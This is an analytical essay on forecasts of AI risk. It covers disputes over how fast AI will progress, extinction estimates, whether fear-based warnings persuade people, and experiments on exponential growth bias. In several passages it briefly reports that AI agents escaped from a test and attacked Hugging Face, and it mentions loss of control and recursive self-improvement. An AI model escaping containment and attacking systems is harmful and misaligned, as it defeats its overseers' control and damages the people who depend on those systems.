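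He has also said what would count against his view. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked him whether AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where training data is easy to get, and then apply them to tasks where data is hard to collect. He agreed that significant success at this would be a point against his thesis. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as through recursive self-improvement, but added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

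The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects that discontinuity. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. So the two sides disagree more about whether a few AI companies can speed up their own research than about how quickly businesses adopt new tools.

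METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, perhaps 80%, but the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress is becoming more expensive, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. After METR's report, several prominent forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they were right but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

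### Harm doesn't wait for adoption

Slow adoption protects people from some risks much better than from others. A hospital needs regulatory approval, new procedures and trained staff before it can use AI for diagnosis, but a criminal can use it for hacking without any of these. Loss of control could begin inside an AI company before any customer has bought the system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test. The constraints Pethokoukis describes are therefore good reasons to doubt sudden mass unemployment or explosive growth, but they offer little protection against a cyberattack.

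However, some kinds of harm have their own bottlenecks. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they could not rule out extinction, but all three routes required human action, and anyone attempting one would have to overcome significant constraints. This finding is more relevant to catastrophic risk than anything about office software. It applies less well to harm that software can do by itself, and the constraints could weaken if AI became better at getting people to help or at controlling machines.

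Vermeer also objects to how people in the AI industry talk about extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Vermeer says such predictions look like quantitative forecasts by qualified people but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds Marcus's view that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields they expect the disaster to come from.

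AI researchers have evidence about capability that the public lacks, because they can use unreleased models. But the probability of extinction also depends on biology, security, military organisation and politics, so an insider's estimate of 10% is better evidence of how fast the models are improving than of how large the risk is.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further, saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she contrasts two estimates. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%.

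The two groups answered different questions, with deadlines a century apart, but that probably doesn't explain an eightyfold difference. Véliz is right that neither number deserves much confidence. But not knowing the probability doesn't make the risk small, and it gives no grounds for choosing 0.38% over 30%. Véliz does lean towards the superforecasters, so she apparently gives some weight to track records. Marcus, by comparison, thinks the latest warnings exaggerate what AI will do soon, but he still finds them plausible and disturbing.

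### Making a contingent future look inevitable

Some critics object to the picture of history behind AI forecasts more than to any particular forecast. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University's government department argue that people who expect AI to transform the world rely on beliefs about technological change that no technical expertise can confirm. To be confident that human-level AI is coming, someone must believe that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will keep following the same pattern, and that technology will continue to progress exponentially. They think being certain of all three takes something closer to faith than to science.

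They trace the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a law of acceleration from the doubling of coal production. Later writers used Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a template for technology in general. In their account, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a future that is "unstoppable", while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sometimes treats exponential growth as a built-in property of technology. This language leaves out the people who decide to build chips, fund companies and train models. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) similarly calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry.

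Fisher and Severini also criticise sceptics who replace the exponential with an S-curve. An S-curve suits something with a natural maximum, such as the share of people who use the internet. Fitting one to the whole history of technology still assumes that history follows a curve, and it also assumes the slowdown it is meant to explain.

Fisher and Severini's most practical worry is that belief in the exponential could help make it come true. If governments and companies think advanced AI is inevitable, each has a reason to get there first, and their spending keeps the curve rising. This could well drive some of the investment in AI. But the same belief can also lead people to try to slow development, as many of those most alarmed by the curve now want to do. People can also extrapolate a trend without believing that the outcome is inevitable. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who consider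 the transformation certain from those who consider it probable, and their criticism is much stronger against the first group. Mowshowitz, though alarmed, says his timelines would lengthen if companies or governments limited the pace of development.

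## The view that alarming forecasts are the wrong way to move people

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their work might kill everyone by the end of 2030. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, and Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about it. Someone who agreed with everything in the post could still make that complaint.

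His post is a fear appeal, a message meant to change behaviour by describing a threat. Some critics of such messages think the threat is exaggerated. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Others take the threat seriously but think frightening people is a poor way to reduce it.

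Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) belong to the second group. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they advise campaigners not to lead with extinction, although they want voters to demand rules that would reduce all the risks of AI, including extinction. All four work in or near advocacy, two at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have practical experience of persuasion, but they are also recommending the kind of strategy their organisations pursue.

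### Three barriers

The first barrier Trippenbach and colleagues describe is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they play down or reject the message. The team expects a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then provoke this reaction.

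The second reason alarming forecasts fail to persuade people is exponential growth bias, the tendency to picture exponential growth as closer to a straight line. A scenario such as *AI 2027* depends on AI progress speeding up, so readers with this bias will find it unrealistic. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about something else, while people who think the public should be more alarmed conclude that someone should explain exponential growth.

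The third barrier is that an AI takeover has no connection with the listener's own life. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that changed public opinion. They explain this apparent exception by pointing out that millions of people in 1983 had lived through the Second World War and knew what a bombed city looked like.

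If that is right, the third barrier can weaken as people gain experience of AI. By the time Coxon wrote, AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, so his readers had a real example to think of. Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. He thinks the post's reach and the political climate made the difference this time, more than the argument did. The incidents may have contributed to that climate, though nobody has shown that they did.

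Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three barriers from research on other subjects and had no experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI.

### Searches, polls and a message test

Their evidence about AI itself comes from Google searches. They found that few people searched for "AI extinction" between 2021 and 2025, even after prominent researchers signed a public statement about the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. This is suggestive, but someone who fears losing control of AI may never search for "AI extinction", and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves call search data a limited guide.

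In various polls cited for this view, about 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI, so the polls don't show that people are indifferent to this larger risk. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of roughly 10,000 people in five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The questions differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that fewer people worry about loss of control. When people listed the most important problems, though, AI as a whole ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

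Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would lead to action. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Jobs scored highest on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

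This method only ranks messages against each other. The survey had no group that saw no message, so even the lowest-ranked message could make people more likely to act than hearing nothing. Respondents also reported what they found persuasive, which may differ from what would get them to act. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower its score, as an odd line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Bad wording alone is less likely to explain the result for existential risk, which did badly in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

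People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain rather than take political action. Shumer's essay encourages the same private response by advising readers to save money and practise using AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms people already recognise, particularly those to jobs and children, and then turning the resulting pressure into general rules. They would first approach two groups that are unusually likely to vote, protest or sign petitions: keen AI users who fear for their own jobs, and somewhat older, more affluent people who worry about society as a whole. They estimate that the two groups total about 51 million people in the five countries.

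### When a forecast sounds like prophecy

A New York Times essay from September 2026, which the Romanian outlet Antena 3 carried in translation, criticises the form of these warnings more than their subject. It places Coxon at the end of a series of alarms about climate change, COVID-19 and AI, all of which evoke a sudden loss of control. The people who raise them draw a rising line and call it humanity's possible fate. The essay argues that they sound like prophets even when they want to prevent that outcome, and that each prophecy leaves out much complicated human behaviour.

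The main example for this view is COVID. People who compare AI with February 2020 remember the shock of exponential growth, but cases did not keep growing exponentially for long. Governments imposed restrictions, and a huge share of humanity complied out of both fear and duty. When mass vaccination began in December 2020, only about a third of Americans had been infected.

Alarm helped slow the spread of infection in 2020, when frightened people had something to do, such as staying at home, so this example doesn't show that alarm is useless. It also shows that a successful warning can look foolish afterwards, because the people who heed it help to make the forecast wrong. The essay concedes that many forecasts of AI progress have proved strangely accurate, especially in fields with clear rules such as programming and mathematics. Someone who dismisses a warning because it sounds like prophecy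 may therefore be dismissing a good forecast.

Dates make a warning especially easy to ridicule. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls a 2018 retweet by the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, which her opponents took to mean that humanity had until 2023 to solve climate change. When 2023 came, the activist Charlie Kirk and others pointed out that everyone was still here. That was a poor rebuttal because it confused a deadline for action with a date of extinction. Coxon has left himself open to the same ridicule. He put the chance of everyone dying by the end of the decade at more than 10%, so even if his estimate is right, the most likely outcome may well be that people are alive in 2030 and mocking it.

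Repeated alarms can also wear people out. *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026), a column in Il Foglio, describes a summer of anxiety over climate articles, followed in September by researchers announcing that AI would kill everyone. The columnist doubts that this helps either cause much. An earlier essay, *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, warns of fatalism, because people who believe humanity is bound to destroy itself have little reason to fight for its survival. Both complaints depend on whether frightened people think they can do anything about the threat, which is also the main question in the psychology of fear appeals.

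### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

Early theorists thought of fear as a matter of dose. A moderate amount would motivate people, while too much would make them avoid the subject or attack the message. In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed instead that a threat sets off two processes, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* calls danger control and fear control. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, predicts which of them will win:

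1. The listener judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they consider the recommended response. They ask whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If the answer to both is yes, they try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends.
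4. If either answer is no, they try to control their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is a crank.

A leaflet about a dangerous disease can tell readers where to get vaccinated. Coxon's post described the most severe threat possible, one facing every reader, and by Forlini's account suggested nothing they could do about it. Witte's model would predict a lot of fear control.

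Adding "write to your representative" to an alarming forecast would fix only half of the problem. Most people can write a letter, but many will doubt that it could influence an AI company. Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who takes it, a letter about AI matters only if many others write too, so a campaigner also has to convince people that others will. It can be easier to give a powerful audience something useful to do. For example, Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena METR's full report on Anthropic, which its members have the power to do.

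Witte's model and the three barriers lead to different advice. Campaigners should talk about something other than extinction if people reject the warnings because they can't bear to think about death, but if people reject them because they feel helpless, campaigners can keep warning about extinction and offer a more effective way to respond.

### What experiments in other fields found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of a comparison group. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The average effect was d = 0.29, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations between the group averages. If scores follow a bell curve,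 the average person who received the fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested two versions of the claim about efficacy. The data supported the weak version, that a fear appeal works less well if it doesn't assure people that they can act effectively, but not the strong version, that such an appeal backfires. Forlini therefore points to a real weakness in Coxon's post, but it doesn't follow that Coxon would have done better to say nothing.

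The results also cast some doubt on the argument about death. Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory about when mentioning it should help or hurt, and the data supported none of them. Those predictions concerned things like whether the recommended behaviour boosts self-esteem, so their failure doesn't rule out a special reluctance to think about human extinction. The data also didn't show that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

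However, an average drawn largely from personal risks may not apply to AI. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when the behaviour had to be repeated, and political pressure usually takes repeated effort. Only 71 of the studies measured fear directly, so although the result shows that messages depicting danger can persuade people, it doesn't establish that fear is the reason.

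Researchers still disagree about the evidence on fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which opponents argue that these messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues themselves cite a 2013 meta-analysis that found negative effects.

Scaring people is easier than changing what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combines 13 experiments, with 3,044 participants in total, on road safety messages. In the experiments that measured fear, the messages raised it strongly, with a correlation of 0.64. That corresponds to a d of about 1.7, almost six times the average persuasive effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. This ratio is only a rough indication, because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

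*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Participants could also take a more effortful action, working through pages of a tedious number-checking task to have real trees planted, and the doom message made them do less of it.

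Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find this kind of backfire. Fear may not be the cause, though, because several other interventions also reduced tree planting and none increased it. Checking numbers is also quite unlike joining a campaign. Support for climate policies is closer to what AI campaigners want, and the most effective intervention, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, raised it by only 2.6%. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat Coxon's 150 million views as a sign that people will act, since the gloomy message was best at getting people to share. Experiments with messages about AI would provide more direct evidence than experiments about trees or driving.

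### Warning people because it is true

All this research is about what persuades people, but a warning can also serve to inform them. A doctor who finds that a patient has a one-in-ten chance of dying shares the news even though it may cause distress or fail to change the patient's habits. People with inside knowledge of AI companies can argue that they owe the public the same candour. Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, thought the biggest surprise of the Coxon affair was how few people already knew what the builders of AI believed. Telling people was worthwhile even if most did nothing about it.

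A duty to tell the truth also includes saying how uncertain a forecast is. A doctor's estimate of one in ten usually comes from the records of many similar patients, while an AI researcher's comes from a chain of arguments that nobody has been able to test, as Vermeer objected. Anyone who repeats the researcher's number should explain this. Campaigners can also talk truthfully about jobs and children. But if extinction is their real reason for campaigning and they don't say so, supporters who find out later may feel used.

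The choice of message can also affect which laws people ask for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit the process could stop at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans.

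An age limit would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Even mandatory testing before release could come too late if a model does harm while a company is still training it or using it internally. Audits would help more if the auditors could inspect unreleased models. A campaign about jobs might well lead to retraining schemes or income support, which may be good policies but would not change the pace of AI development. Suppose a message about children wins twice as many supporters as one about extinction, but the resulting laws are only a third as likely to cover unreleased models. If a law's chance of passing is proportional to its support, a campaigner who mainly fears extinction would do better with the message about extinction.

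## How people estimate exponential growth in experiments

People who want more alarm about AI and campaigners who would rather talk about jobs both assume that most people picture exponential growth as closer to a straight line. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe the research documenting it as wide and robust. The errors are enormous in many experiments, but their size depends heavily on how researchers ask the question, and people do fairly well on the kind of question that AI forecasters usually ask.

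### From pollution to compound interest

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend a series of rising pollution figures by intuition. People's estimates were far too low whether they saw the figures in tables or in graphs, according to the review of this research in Meikle (2018), *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation on how people judge progress in AI. Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a formula:

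b(t) = α · N₀ · (1 + r)^(β·t)

N₀ is the starting value, r is the growth rate per period, and b(t) is what someone believes the quantity will be after t periods. For someone who estimates correctly, α and β are both 1. If β is below 1, people answer as though less time passes than really does, and an α above 1 partly offsets this by multiplying every estimate by the same factor. If β is 0.5 and α is 1, the error grows with the quantity, so a fourfold increase looks twofold and a thousandfold increase looks about 32-fold.

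Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people underestimate exponential growth because it is presented as numbers. In three experiments published in 1979, they used duckweed spreading across a pond instead, and people still underestimated the growth. They had reported in 1978 that giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations. If the same is true of AI, adding new models to METR's chart won't do much to improve viewers' intuition about the trend.

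The usual definition of exponential growth bias comes from research on household finance, where Stango and Zinman (2009) called it "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) adopted this wording for its review of research on epidemics. Economists care about the bias because it can affect decisions about saving and borrowing. At 7% interest, $1,000 grows to almost $15,000 in 40 years, but someone who adds $70 a year in their head expects $3,800 and may see little point in saving. The same mistake makes a long loan look cheaper than it is.

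Levy and Tasoff later proposed another formula, in which a person's belief is a weighted average of the exponential and the straight line:

b(t) = w · N₀ · (1 + r)^t + (1 − w) · N₀ · (1 + r·t)

A person with w = 1 estimates exponential growth accurately, and a person with w = 0 treats it as linear. Both formulas only predict people's answers, and people may not do these calculations in their heads.

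### Guessing coronavirus cases in March 2020

During the coronavirus pandemic, psychologists could study how people perceived real exponential growth that they cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with American participants in the second half of March 2020.

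In the first study, people guessed the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days, from Tuesday to Saturday. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, so they missed how fast the outbreak was speeding up. They underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%. This figure is the error in growth, not in the number of cases, which they overestimated on the first three days and underestimated on the last two.

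Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did and overestimated the early numbers more. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus. That is plausible, but they measured participants' ideology, not whether participants had heard or believed the remarks.

Poor memory could also explain part of the result. Someone who only roughly remembered that week's figures would give similar numbers for every day, which would be too high at the start and too low at the end. The third study avoids this problem because its participants estimated future figures.

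In the second study, the researchers tested whether a warning would improve people's guesses. Half of the participants first read three sentences saying that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day, and that American cases were doubling every three days. The warning brought guesses closer to the true curve but only partly corrected them. People who read it also supported social distancing more than the control group did. However, the control group did not learn the doubling time, so the warning gave its readers a useful fact as well as correcting a mistake.

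In the third study, all participants saw the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated how many cases there would be in 15 days. Half answered straight away. The others first made four intermediate guesses, one for each doubling, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as high (an increase of 173%). Five doublings multiply a number by 32, and the intermediate guesses raised the estimates by the equivalent of about one and a half doublings. Participants who made these guesses were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

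These experiments are well suited to showing that a better grasp of growth can change opinions, because participants were randomly assigned to receive help. The p-values for the increases in support were 0.019 and 0.024, so differences at least this large would occur about one time in fifty if the help had no effect. These p-values are reasonable evidence that support rose, but they don't measure how much. People with higher estimates of future cases also tended to support distancing more, which is consistent with the estimates having changed their minds.

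A similar lesson about AI might change people's forecasts without changing which policies they support. Participants in March 2020 already believed that more infections were bad and that staying apart would reduce them, but someone who learns how fast AI time horizons are doubling still has to decide whether longer horizons are dangerous and what would help.

### Doubling times and growth rates

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a problem affects exponential growth bias. Their 459 participants were students at Swiss universities, many of them in law, medicine or architecture and none in science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Without any measures, cases would grow by 26% a day and reach about a million in 30 days. With hand-washing and social distancing,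 growth would fall to 9% a day, and cases would reach about 13,000 in the same period.

Each student saw one of four versions. Each version expressed growth as either a daily percentage or the equivalent doubling time, which was three days without measures and eight with them. It then asked either how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million. The students also estimated how many cases the measures would prevent or how many days the measures would gain. The researchers asked them not to use calculators.

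| Version | Median answer without measures | Share underestimating growth | Median benefit of measures | Share underestimating the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, number of cases | 15,000 cases | 90% | 8,600 cases | 94% |
| Doubling time, number of cases | 256,000 cases | 67% | 82,000 cases | 87% |
| Percentage, number of days | 30 days | 42% | 60 days | 44% |
| Doubling time, number of days | 30 days | 21% | 50 days | 36% |
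| Correct answer | about 1 million cases, or 30 days | | about 985,000 cases, or 50 days | |

People given a daily growth percentage are tempted to multiply it by the number of days. Adding 26% of 974 each day for 30 days gives about 7,600 new cases, or 8,600 in total, and the median answer of 15,000 was not much higher. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, with α set to 1, this median corresponds to a β of about 0.39, as though 12 days had passed instead of 30. A doubling time makes the repeated multiplication explicit, and the ten doublings in 30 days are easy to count. Even so, the median answer from students given the doubling time was a case count the disease would reach on day 24.

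Students estimated slower growth more accurately. At 9% a day, the correct answer was about 13,000 cases and the median student said 5,000, which corresponds to a β of 0.63. When growth was stated as a doubling time of eight days, the median was 15,000, slightly too high. So people don't apply the same β to every problem, and the bias gets worse as growth speeds up.

Asking for a time also makes the same misjudgement look smaller. An answer of 15,000 cases instead of a million is wrong by a factor of about 67, but it is only 18 days behind the true curve. The students who were asked for a number of days did better than that, and their median answer was exactly right. The scoring slightly exaggerates their advantage, because it counted an answer of 30 days as unbiased but an answer of 950,000 cases as an underestimate.

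People who discuss AI usually describe its growth by a doubling time and ask when it will reach some level, such as a one-month time horizon. Of the four versions, this is closest to the one that misled the fewest students. A claim that AI will be thousands of times more capable by 2030 is closer to the versions in which students estimated a number of cases, where people's intuition is much worse. O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000-fold forecast and a forecast of when AI will handle two-week tasks can come from the same curve, but readers are more likely to judge the date correctly.

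### Underrating the effect of slowing down

In the first version, the median student thought hand-washing and distancing would prevent 8,600 cases, less than a hundredth of the true number. Schonger and Sele call this error mitigation bias. It comes partly from underestimating the growth, since someone who expects only 15,000 cases can't believe that the measures would prevent a million.

Many students were also inconsistent. Their estimate of the number of cases prevented should have equaled the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measures. Among those who answered the question about the measures first, 66% of the percentage group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave an estimate smaller than this difference, so doubling times didn't help these students to be consistent.

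Students estimated the benefit of slower growth more consistently when they first forecast the number of cases under both faster and slower growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) compared each student's estimate of the cases prevented with the difference between that student's two forecasts. When students estimated the benefit first, each extra case in this difference went with only 0.37 extra cases prevented in the percentage group and 0.14 in the doubling-time group, whereas consistent answers would give 1. When students made the forecasts first, the figures rose to 0.69 and 0.81. Someone explaining the benefit of slower growth could therefore ask listeners to work out both futures before comparing them.

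This result complicates the argument that people who underestimate exponential growth are simply not alarmed enough, because they may also underestimate the benefit of slowing it. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold. Someone with poor intuition about both figures would miss most of the difference, even if they were already worried about AI.

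### Knowing about the bias

Near the end of the study, Schonger and Sele showed the students the question about unchecked growth again and asked how well most other participants had answered it. In the two versions about the number of cases, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that others had guessed too low. They were right, but most of them had guessed too low themselves.

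In the versions about time, 66% of the students thought that most others had overestimated how long the disease would take to reach a million cases. Only 42% and 21% had made that mistake. The students seem to have known that people generally underestimate exponential growth, but not when this happens.

Schonger and Sele compare exponential growth bias to an optical illusion, since a person can know that two lines are equally long and still see one as longer. Knowing that people guess too low also isn't enough to work out how much to correct. Someone who doubles their estimate of 15,000 cases for this reason may feel cautious and still be wrong by a factor of 33. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the people who understood exponential growth least were especially sure of their forecasts.

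People can correct their intuitions about exponential growth with arithmetic, such as Bartlett's rule for turning a percentage into a doubling time. The intermediate guesses in the study by Lammers and colleagues probably worked because they also gave people a procedure to follow. Earlier researchers had often failed to reduce the bias by teaching people about it, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that they succeeded because the virus mattered to people personally. But the Swiss students were living through the same pandemic, and their awareness didn't protect them from the bias. A procedure that breaks the growth into steps seems more likely to help than a warning, at least for people without a calculator.

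### Reading growth from a chart

Most people who hear about exponential progress in AI see it on a chart. Earlier studies disagreed about whether a linear or a logarithmic axis misleads people more. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that this depended on the task. They analysed the answers of 95 students in Lithuania, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw invented COVID-19 figures for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The Czech outbreak followed the same course as the Spanish one, but later.

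Students read past data much more accurately with a linear axis than with a logarithmic one. When asked for the number of new Spanish cases on a particular day, 86% of those with a linear axis answered correctly, against 42% with a logarithmic axis. On the logarithmic axis, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students chose 500, as they would on a linear scale. Another question asked whether Spanish cases had increased more between days 4 and 5 or between days 6 and 7. With the logarithmic axis, 52% thought the increases were equal, apparently because the line rose by the same distance.

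The logarithmic axis was better for predictions. When the students were asked whether Czech cases would come to resemble Spain's or Finland's, 96% of those with a logarithmic axis correctly chose Spain, compared with 60% of the others. They then predicted the number of new Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640. Students with a linear axis guessed too low, averaging 282 among the language students and 414 among the computer scientists. Students with a logarithmic axis guessed too high.

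Someone who sees METR's line on a logarithmic axis may therefore judge its direction well but misread how much longer the tasks are becoming. They may also overestimate where the line will be in a few years. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people made such overestimates with smooth exponential data but not with noisy data. The points on METR's chart are scattered, so people may be less likely to overestimate there. Their own experiment tested understanding and doesn't show which kind of axis makes people more worried.

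Mathematical training made no significant difference at first, although the computer science students were more confident. After a two-slide lesson, the computer science students with a linear axis raised their average prediction from 414 to 615, very close to the correct value, while the language students went from 282 to 406. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer charts or from having a second try, because the second round showed the same data with extra labels and gridlines, and no group answered twice without a lesson.

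### Unwelcome conclusions about AI

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) applied this research to AI. Its two experiments, with several hundred American participants, examined exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true. Participants tended to underestimate AI's capabilities, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. They also rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

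The university's release accidentally shows how hard exponential growth is to picture. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times makes "more than 184 billion dollars". The true figure is 2⁶⁴ cents, or about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. A penny passes 184 billion dollars on its 45th doubling, so the quoted figure leaves out about 20 doublings. The mistake may only be a unit error, but 184 billion dollars sounds so large that a reader is unlikely to question it.

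Meikle had tested the same two ideas in six studies for his 2018 dissertation, with Bonner as chair of his committee. In one study, 455 people imagined putting a dollar in a bank and guessed, without calculating, what it would grow to. At 10% interest, the correct answer after 20 years is $6.73. The median error was $3.73, exactly what someone would be off by after adding ten cents a year and answering $3. At 50% interest, the correct answer after 20 years is $3,325, and the median error was $3,285. Nearly everyone guessed too low, so a typical answer must have been around $40.

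The evidence that this bias also distorts beliefs about AI is weaker. In another of the studies, 213 people estimated when AI had done or would do various tasks. The median participant expected AI to beat a professional poker player in 2020 and to identify types of cancer in 2030, though Meikle counted both as done by 2017. But the task didn't ask about growth, and participants could have made these errors because they hadn't heard about the achievements, not because they misunderstood exponential growth.

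The results of a third study contradicted the hypothesis. Meikle expected the public to give later dates for AI milestones than experts had given in earlier surveys. He asked some of his 388 participants when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the rest when a computer could pass for a human in an hour of written conversation. The median participant asked about jobs saw an even chance by 2040, compared with 2045 for the median expert. For the conversation, the dates were 2030 and 2040. The expert surveys were several years older, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, people who are bad at compound interest don't necessarily expect AI to progress slowly. They may get their dates from films, news stories or experts rather than by extending a curve.

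The study closest to the paper's second finding had 802 participants. They said how much more or less intelligent humans were than computers, then chose how fast computers were improving, from 1% to 250% a year. The researcher compounded that rate over 50 years, starting from their first answer, and asked whether they agreed with the result. For example, someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers were improving by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

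Agreement that computers would overtake humans averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.54 for chimpanzees. The gap was larger among people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year (4.31 against 4.89). Meikle attributes the gap to people disliking the thought of computers overtaking humans but not chimpanzees. This is plausible, but the effect is small, and both averages are slightly above the middle of the scale, so "rejected" is a strong word for how people responded. They might also have thought that computers were already closer to overtaking chimpanzees, which would make the chimpanzee claim easier to believe without wishful thinking.

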